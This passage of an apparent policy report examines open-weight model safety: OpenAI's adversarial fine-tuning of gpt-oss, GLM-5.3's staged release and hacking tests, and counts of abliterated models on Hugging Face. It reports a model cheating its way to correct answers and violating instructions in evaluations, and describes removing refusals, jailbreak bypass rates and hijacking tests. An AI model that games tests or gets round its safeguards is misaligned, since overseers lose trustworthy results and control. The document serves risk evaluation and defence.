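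The trend could also reverse, with filtering becoming less effective as models grow beyond a certain size. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few texts the filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a user finds with a search tool.

A newer method, which suppresses a subject during pretraining, may raise the cost of an attack further. *DETER* (2026) compares it with filtering and reports that the fine-tuning needed to undo the suppression grew more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. At the largest size, it was nearly 14 times what was needed to undo RMU, which did about as well as filtering. If such gains continued in models with hundreds of billions of weights, an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars, too much for most individuals but not for a well-funded group.

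## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before an irreversible release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had trained both to refuse harmful requests and had filtered some weapons-related text out of their training data, although the filtering apparently made little difference to what the larger model could do in biology. OpenAI expected determined attackers to remove the refusals, and it could not recall the models once they were published. It therefore had to judge before the release how dangerous they would be without refusals.

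Developers of other open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI point out that such tests cover only the released version, which attackers can change. The team instead used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, in which they trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured how capable it had become.

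### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch. At $5 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 200,000 chip-hours, about a tenth of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, by comparison, cost $200 at most.

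OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program rewards the attempts that meet a chosen standard. Rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. OpenAI then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking. The biology version practised using a web browser and studied specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to find. The hacking version practised on 264 puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI did not publish the weights of either version.

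The researchers compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. They chose o3 because OpenAI had rated it below "High" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful question into innocent ones.

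### What the tests found

Fine-tuning considerably improved gpt-oss's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still scored below o3 on three of the four main tests.

| Biology test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss and experts | Tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Tuned gpt-oss and other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | below | 1 point above | about level with Kimi K2 |
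| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final version of the model, also puts o3 ahead on the first test, but only by one point, which is too small a difference to matter. The tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. Before tuning and without a browser, however, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near its level on most tests. On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528.

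Fine-tuning barely helped with hacking. On professional-level puzzles kept out of the training data, the tuned model's score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals didn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

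Repeated attempts would help more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. Someone searching for flaws in software on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would risk discovery.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. Some of this work changed the results. According to METR (2025), an early version of the test on published laboratory procedures overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected the test and retested all the models.

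The reviewers worked under tight constraints, though. METR was under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

METR also asked OpenAI what would qualify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore know that the tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far o3 was below High. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold because it had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, so the safety margin may have been thin.

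OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the tuned model did not reach High in hacking or in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also judged that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It says these findings contributed to its decision to publish.

### The case for judging releases by marginal risk

OpenAI estimated the marginal risk of gpt-oss by comparing it with open-weight models that were already available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies the idea to deliberate misuse and counts web search among the existing tools.

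Supporters of this approach argue that withholding gpt-oss would have prevented little harm, because someone who wanted help with biology could have downloaded Kimi K2 and probably got much the same help. They add that researchers and small companies would have lost a useful model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) agrees that considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger.

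A stricter standard could also be hard to apply fairly. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that precautionary laws give developers little guidance beyond opaque risk thresholds and norms shaped mainly by companies that host their own models. It says this discourages the release of capable open models whose properties are uncertain.

A proper analysis of marginal risk takes more than a comparison of test scores. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method:

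1. Describe the threat.
2. Assess the risk that already exists.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Show what the release would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

OpenAI's study describes the threat in detail and is open about its uncertainty, but it says much less about defences. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what gpt-oss would add only by test scores. Those scores don't reflect how easy a model is to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If another model with the same scores needs much more hardware, publishing gpt-oss still gives more people access to those abilities.

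The comparisons were also uneven. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, and correcting for it would strengthen OpenAI's case. The comparison with o3 understates what publishing gpt-oss added, because it used a version of o3 without refusals that the public could not access. Anyone misusing the public version had to get past its safeguards and risked losing their account.

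### A baseline that keeps rising

The baseline for comparison rose while OpenAI was testing. The company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the tuned gpt-oss outperformed in the tests with SecureBio. Other developers then released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which OpenAI found were competitive with the tuned gpt-oss. These releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself was no safer.

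Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose a rule lets each release raise the best available score on a dangerous skill by up to *ε* points. If *C₀* is the best score at the start and *Cₙ* the best score after *n* releases, the rule allows

*Cₙ − C₀ ≤ n × ε*

With a limit of 3 points per release, ten releases could add 30 points without any developer breaking the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set the total risk they will tolerate. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning about successive open-weight releases and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

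OpenAI did have an absolute limit, because it would have to treat a model that reached High differently whatever rival models could do. The limit is less useful to outsiders while the exact thresholds are secret. Other developers may have no such limit. A developer that releases a model whenever a rival's model is already as capable can justify almost any release that follows the leader.

The baseline set by hosted models also changes over time. In August 2025, scoring below o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a hosted model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An open-weight model could be well below Astra and still be very dangerous. Open-weight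 models generally trail hosted ones by months, so most would pass a test that only required them to be less capable than hosted models.

Open-weight models have also far exceeded the hacking results of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published security fixes for Firefox to build working exploits before users received the fixes.

Defences can slow the rise in risk. If software companies repair flaws faster, or DNA synthesis laboratories screen orders better, a more capable model may add little danger. But someone has to check that those improvements have happened before counting on them in a release decision.

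### Why prompts give only a lower bound

Applying any limit, absolute or marginal, requires knowing what a model can do, and prompting alone cannot establish this for an open-weight model. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it exceeded the expert score.

A tester who uses only prompts is looking for the worst behaviour of one fixed set of weights. An attacker who has the weights can try the same prompts and can also change the weights. Since the attacker is free to leave the weights alone,

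*worst behaviour under prompts ≤ worst behaviour under prompts and tampering*

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) therefore proposes that evaluators attack a model's weights and internal activity as well as its inputs. The researchers tried both kinds of attack on models with safety fine-tuning and on models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. A few factors explained much of how well a model resisted the attacks, so evaluators may learn a lot from only a few attacks. When some forms of tampering succeeded against a model, prompt-based attacks that the researchers had set aside tended to succeed too, so tampering tests can help developers of hosted models anticipate new jailbreaks.

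A tampering test also gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because testers try some of the possible changes. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, used fairly simple tools and did not restore the documents it had filtered from the original training data. Casper and colleagues want evaluators to consider other changes, such as editing particular facts in a model or removing parts of it. They list how to choose changes for a worst-case test as an open problem. Even so, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model they know of whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

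Attackers can also use methods developed after the test, such as newer software to manage the model's work or training on the answers of stronger models. Wallace and colleagues tried some methods of this kind in 2025, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor to o3 and having it choose among several possible next steps, but none improved performance by more than four percentage points. This is good evidence that 2025 methods could not bring out much hidden hacking ability, but weaker evidence about 2026 methods, especially since better supporting software might prevent some of the model's failures in time management and tool use.

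A test of the original model also does not cover its derivatives. OpenAI's threat model did not include, for example, a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the result, which others could build on. METR notes that such a case was outside the scope of its review. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the models in use differ more from the tested model with each generation of derivatives, and that no mechanism exists to test those derivatives before people use them.

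### What OpenAI could do after the release

OpenAI rolled back the faulty GPT-4o update, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss after release. It can still offer improved models and separate tools, such as the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, which it released later.

Companies that build products on gpt-oss took on much of the responsibility for protection. OpenAI tells them they may need extra safeguards to match those in its own services. gpt-oss resisted known jailbreaks about as well as the hosted o4-mini, but was generally worse at following a company's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. A company that just writes "do not discuss this subject" into those instructions therefore gets less protection than it would with o4-mini. Once the company notices a jailbreak, it can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist it.

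People removed the refusals from gpt-oss after its release, as OpenAI had expected. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of these "abliterated" versions. Unrestricted copies are therefore easy to find, but OpenAI has no usage records that would show how many people cause harm with them.

### Proportional evaluation

Testing a tampered version of an open-weight model before release measures what attackers will have after they remove the safeguards, while the developer can still decide not to publish. Some critics conclude that testing before release is pointless because attackers will use a modified version. This objection applies to tests that only count refusals. An article in Tech Policy Press rejects the critics' conclusion and argues that the US government's risk reviews should include open-weight models.

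Few developers run tests suited to open weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluations, designed largely for hosted models, miss risks specific to open weights, and they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches to correct this. Only one family met all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

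Most developers would have to change what they test before publishing if they adopted the proposal. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* shows how testing could be kept proportionate. It reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best hosted ones. It also says developers should test again after any material change to the training data, the methods, the model's tools or the form of release.

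Few small developers could repeat OpenAI's study, which used the company's own reinforcement-learning system and simulated an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars. They could still remove the model's refusals and measure what it can then do, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with 51 harmful training examples. That may be enough for a small model well behind its rivals, but it won't show the developer of a model near the frontier what capabilities a well-funded attacker could add.

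## GLM-5.3: a staged release and what followed

On 14 August 2026, a year after OpenAI published gpt-oss, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with much stronger hacking skills than gpt-oss. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is a staged release, in which a few vetted users get access before everyone else. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, as saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

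### The announcement

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as its June release, GLM-5.2, but gave it longer and more varied practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments specifically to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the title of Z.ai's announcement, which called the cyber capabilities "emergent", a word AI researchers usually use for abilities nobody aimed for. If Axios is right, Z.ai could have reduced the danger during training by leaving that practice out of the version it meant to publish, though some of the skill would probably have come anyway from training the model to program.

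The company compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks. In a timed test, it completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

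Security partners then evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai next made it available to more users and through its API, and published the weights around the end of August.

The licence on the weights is less clear. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, mentions the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and republish a work almost without conditions. But the article attaches that licence to a model with 320 billion weights, while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts GLM-5.3's base model at 700 billion, so the licence may belong to a different model. This makes little difference to misuse, since criminals ignore licences, but a company that wants to build on GLM-5.3 should check the terms on the model's download page.

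### Which safeguards came with the download

Z.ai described three layers of protection and a "trusted access" programme for the most sensitive functions, but only one of these four measures is built into the model's weights.

| Safeguard | Where it works | When someone runs the weights privately |
|---|---|---|
| Screening risky requests | Z.ai's service | Absent, unless the user adds a filter |
| Monitoring the model's work | Z.ai's service | Z.ai sees nothing |
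| Training the model to reject malicious tasks | The weights | Present, but the user can remove it |
| Keeping sensitive cyber functions for verified users | Z.ai's accounts | Z.ai cannot check who the user is |

Trusted access is the hardest of these to reconcile with publishing the weights. If the published weights are the same as the ones Z.ai hosts, anyone with enough hardware can use the sensitive functions, and the programme restricts only people who use Z.ai's service. Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

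### What governments had found in earlier models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had already examined GLM-5.2's refusals in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers, so the tests excluded any filters Z.ai may run on its service.

The testers first gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The testers then gave it ten long tasks in which it had to build a working exploit, without saying that the purpose was criminal. It never refused, although each task could run for 300 turns.

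Because defenders build exploits too, a developer can't simply train a model to refuse all exploit work. But an attacker doesn't have to state a criminal purpose, so a high refusal rate on openly malicious requests is poor evidence that a model will refuse to help with an attack.

GLM-5.2 did better in tests of hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than the other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system tailored to each model, though not as long as the American hosted models. This resistance protects honest users, who have no reason to remove it. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones.

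CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals before testing, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came next, launching on 16 July with the weights due by 27 July. The American and British institutes tested it together between those dates. In their preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran it on AISI's simulated corporate network, which has a 32-step attack path. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for two hosted models tested earlier.

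The simulated network has no defenders, and the attacker is not penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has directed it to and given it a way in.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from crashing V8 to running the attacker's own code, and the score is the share of milestones reached. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models for this test to measure the models' full capabilities.

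| Model | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4%, later 24% | CAISI, then UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Z.ai (as reported) |

GLM-5.2's two scores differ by more than two points, so small gaps in this table mean little, and Z.ai's set-up may have differed from the institutes'. Such differences are far too small to explain the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed the jump on 30 October, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

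Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best hosted models did so in 20 on average.

### Tests of GLM-5.3 after publication

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, more than two weeks after the weights became public. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

Anthropic followed on 29 September with a comparison of GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public in April because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). With that many attempts, a gap of 1.5 points could easily be chance. On a second test, which required full control of programs from 100 open-source tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview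 in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on a real target, a private copy of a popular browser. The model worked for a day, and a researcher spent less than an hour supervising it. It found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

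Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells access to the models that come out best in this comparison, and chose the tests. Other sources still give good support to its findings about GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI and the Japanese institute also found a large advance. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, used GLM-5.3 to build a Firefox exploit that could take files from a user who merely visited a web page. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag also fits a near-tie with a model from April.

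The bypass rates have less support, though they agree with CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 and with years of research on refusal training. Claude runs behind a host's filters, which a downloaded GLM-5.3 lacks. The comparison between them therefore fairly describes what an attacker would face in each case, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic is better than Z.ai at training a model to refuse.

In October the security company Irregular published tests of GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. Such cheating can inflate a test score if the testers don't notice it. It is also a problem for defenders, who need a model that stays within the systems they have authorised it to examine.

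### What defenders gained

Z.ai presented the release as a service to defenders. It counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The flaws were in operating systems, browser engines and network software, and Axios mentions the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai's partners in this work included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

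Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. SC Media and ChinaTechNews describe more than 1,000 of them as medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes them as critical and high. The total also depends on how carefully people checked each finding. noze points out that in the paper introducing CyberGym, manual review of 759 crashes confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. ChinaTechNews calls Z.ai's 2,436 flaws "verified", which would make them far more valuable than a list of crashes, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it.

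Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and to give some maintainers access to the model. Such projects often rely on volunteers, and few could expect an invitation to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Glasswing participants have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

Z.ai made all of its announced discoveries before it published the weights, when it still controlled who could use GLM-5.3. Like Glasswing's discoveries, they are evidence that the model helps defenders, but neither programme required public weights.

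A better argument for publication is that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach in July after hosted American models, with their guardrails on, had refused to help.

### The argument over harm

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has worked on open models, argued that the warnings had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He would have expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends. Blanco (2026) summarises the argument in *GLM-5.3* by noting that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October.

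A rush of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including GitLab, followed in what people in the security industry called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, "but I'm nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. He also defended his main point with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit. Finding a flaw is one step of several, because an attacker with such an exploit still has to set up a website, get people to visit it and make use of the files.

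We can't tell from the October disclosures which side is right. Attackers might use each flaw, but now that it has been found, it can also be fixed. Researchers using hosted models find such flaws too. Lambert also mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but thinks the industry's long history of hacks makes it a poor guide to new harms.

How much weight the lack of a known attack deserves depends on whether anyone would have noticed one. Suppose criminals carried out *n* serious attacks with GLM-5.3, and each had a probability *p* of being publicly traced to the model. If the attacks are independent,

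*chance of hearing about none = (1 − p)ⁿ*

With 20 attacks and a 20% chance of tracing each one, the chance that none is traced is about 1%, so silence would be strong evidence that the attacks never happened. If the chance of tracing each one is only 2%, that figure rises to 67%, and silence would be very weak evidence. These numbers are invented, but the true *p* is probably low because there's nothing in exploit code to show which model helped write it, nobody keeps records of a private copy, and attackers have good reason not to mention their tools.

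A company that hosts its model can monitor how people use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company found and disrupted on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. No company could compile such a report for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, so the report is not evidence that people misuse Claude more than GLM-5.3.

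Widespread failures of electricity networks or hospitals would be obvious whatever tool the attackers used, so Lambert's evidence is fairly good against the most dramatic forecasts, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. It is weak evidence against a moderate rise in break-ins. It also covers only the first two months, and some attackers prepare for longer.

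### The framework Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote

In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets out how a developer should decide whether to release weights. They ask developers to consider four dimensions of risk:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what supervision people will run the model.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm. The people range from ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own.
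- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. For open weights, this means what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through faster software repairs or screening of DNA orders.

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Z.ai and Concordia AI attach no numbers to this and ask for an overall judgement. Publishing a hosted model's weights makes the environment less supervised and widens the range of possible attackers, even though the model doesn't become more capable. A model that was safe enough to host may therefore be too dangerous to publish, so the framework sets a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

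The judgement places a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions with the refusals removed | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the platforms that host the model | Release in stages, to vetted users, or through an API while deciding about the weights |
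| Red | The model crosses a defined limit, for example in helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release |

The condition for the green zone should be demanding, as it is, because someone will almost certainly remove the refusals. The framework lists GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but doesn't assign it a zone or explain how Z.ai weighed the four dimensions. Readers therefore can't tell why a model that needed vetted access in mid-August was ready for everyone two weeks later.

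The framework also offers little help if a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone. Z.ai and Concordia AI acknowledge that nobody can reverse a release, and say the response must then shift to the "ecosystem". Elsewhere they say this could include watching the modified versions people post publicly, sharing warnings and incident reports, and having download sites and hosting companies check their users' identities. None of these measures would reach a copy on a private machine. They also don't name anyone to lead the response or suggest who would decide that a model belongs in the red zone.

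Z.ai helped write the framework, which readers might use to judge the company's own release, and Wagner, who had praised the delay in August, commented on the draft. Even so, the framework is more candid than most company documents about what open weights make impossible. It calls for developers to test what attackers could turn a model into, and it treats small increases in risk over successive releases as dangerous in themselves.

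### What two weeks could achieve

On 31 July, two weeks before Z.ai's announcement, the American company Thinking Machines Lab published a proposal called *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Z.ai and Concordia AI cite it, along with work by AISI, for the idea that a developer should open access gradually so that it and defenders can monitor uptake at each step. On this view, staging is useful because what people learn at one step can change the next. Z.ai made publication conditional on finishing its safety assessments, but it announced the approximate date before it had finished them, which left little room to change the plan if the assessments went badly.

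Z.ai said it would use the delay to strengthen the safeguards. If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, the refusals in the published weights were still easy to bypass. The filters and monitoring may have improved a good deal, but they run on Z.ai's servers and don't cover copies of the model run elsewhere.

The staged release could also have let independent testers report before the weights were published, a step that can't be reversed. The British and American institutes published preliminary results for Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due, although Moonshot had not presented the gap as a safety measure. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out only after the weights did. Z.ai's partners had access in time, but their announced results concern the flaws the model found in other people's software.

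The staged release gave defenders two more weeks to repair software. They had known that this level of hacking ability was on its way since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The extra two weeks extended their warning to 143 days, an increase of about a tenth. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, so many of the flaws that Z.ai had found were probably still open when the weights came out.

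A 90-day delay would have lasted until 12 November. But on 4 November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 in its tests. From then on, withholding GLM-5.3 would have protected hardly anyone. Z.ai acting alone could have kept this level of ability out of general circulation for about ten weeks longer than it did. Keeping it out for longer than that would have required Moonshot to wait as well.

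## Hugging Face and the monitoring of modified models

A developer that has published a model's weights can't see who uses them. The company that hosts the model and its modified copies, called derivatives, can see more. For most open-weight models that company is Hugging Face, which listed 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026, according to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026).

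### What the platform can see

Hugging Face can see which account uploaded a model, read the description, inspect the files, count the downloads and remove the model. Some uploaders also use a Hugging Face feature that requires people to accept conditions before downloading. Hugging Face can't see what happens to a model after it is downloaded, because the model then runs on someone else's machine.

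*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses weekly records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Records like these show which models are spreading, but not how many people use them, because one company's servers may fetch the same model hundreds of times and one person may download a model once and pass it to hundreds of others. Casper and colleagues say that this lack of information makes it hard to study the risks of open-weight models or to find good points to intervene.

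Hugging Face's partner Protect AI also scans uploads for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. These scans look for files that would attack the computer that opens them. A model that will write ransomware on request can pass the scan because its weights contain no ransomware.

Monitoring what a model does in use is up to whoever runs it. CAISI, which is part of the US standards institute NIST, held three workshops on this subject and reviewed 87 papers. In the resulting report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, list six things to monitor:

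- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service is reliable
- whether people find it understandable and of good quality
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with the rules that apply to it
- what large-scale effects it has on people.

The NIST report found that methods are immature, that organisations share too little information about incidents, and that experts have not settled who should do the monitoring. A hospital that runs a modified model could work on these problems, but a criminal with a private copy won't. The report also leaves out how models spread from one user to another, which Hugging Face is best placed to monitor.

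### How many models have lost their safeguards

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The firm searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used a language model to sort the 17,727 results. It found 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which can run on less powerful hardware. It also found 547 merged models and 178 datasets, for a total of 12,360 entries.

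A Transformer investigation published on 11 November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), gives a lower figure of more than 6,500 models in July. That figure covers models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with one similar term, whereas 10a Labs used 55 search terms and also searched the accounts of known producers. Both methods miss models whose uploaders don't advertise the modification. 10a Labs did not check its automatic sorting against human judgement, so its totals are approximate too.

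The number of modified models grew quickly after a new tool reduced the work of removing refusals to a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new ones a month before the tool came out in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards.

These totals are a poor measure of danger, because most of the models are probably too weak to add much to what a criminal could already do. The most common size was 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. Dombrowski and colleagues found that small models know much less about dangerous biology than large ones, so one derivative of GLM-5.3 could be more dangerous than thousands of these.

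The software that people build on the models is somewhat more informative. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a model without safeguards. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those made for fraud or writing malware. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group overall.

### One removal in October

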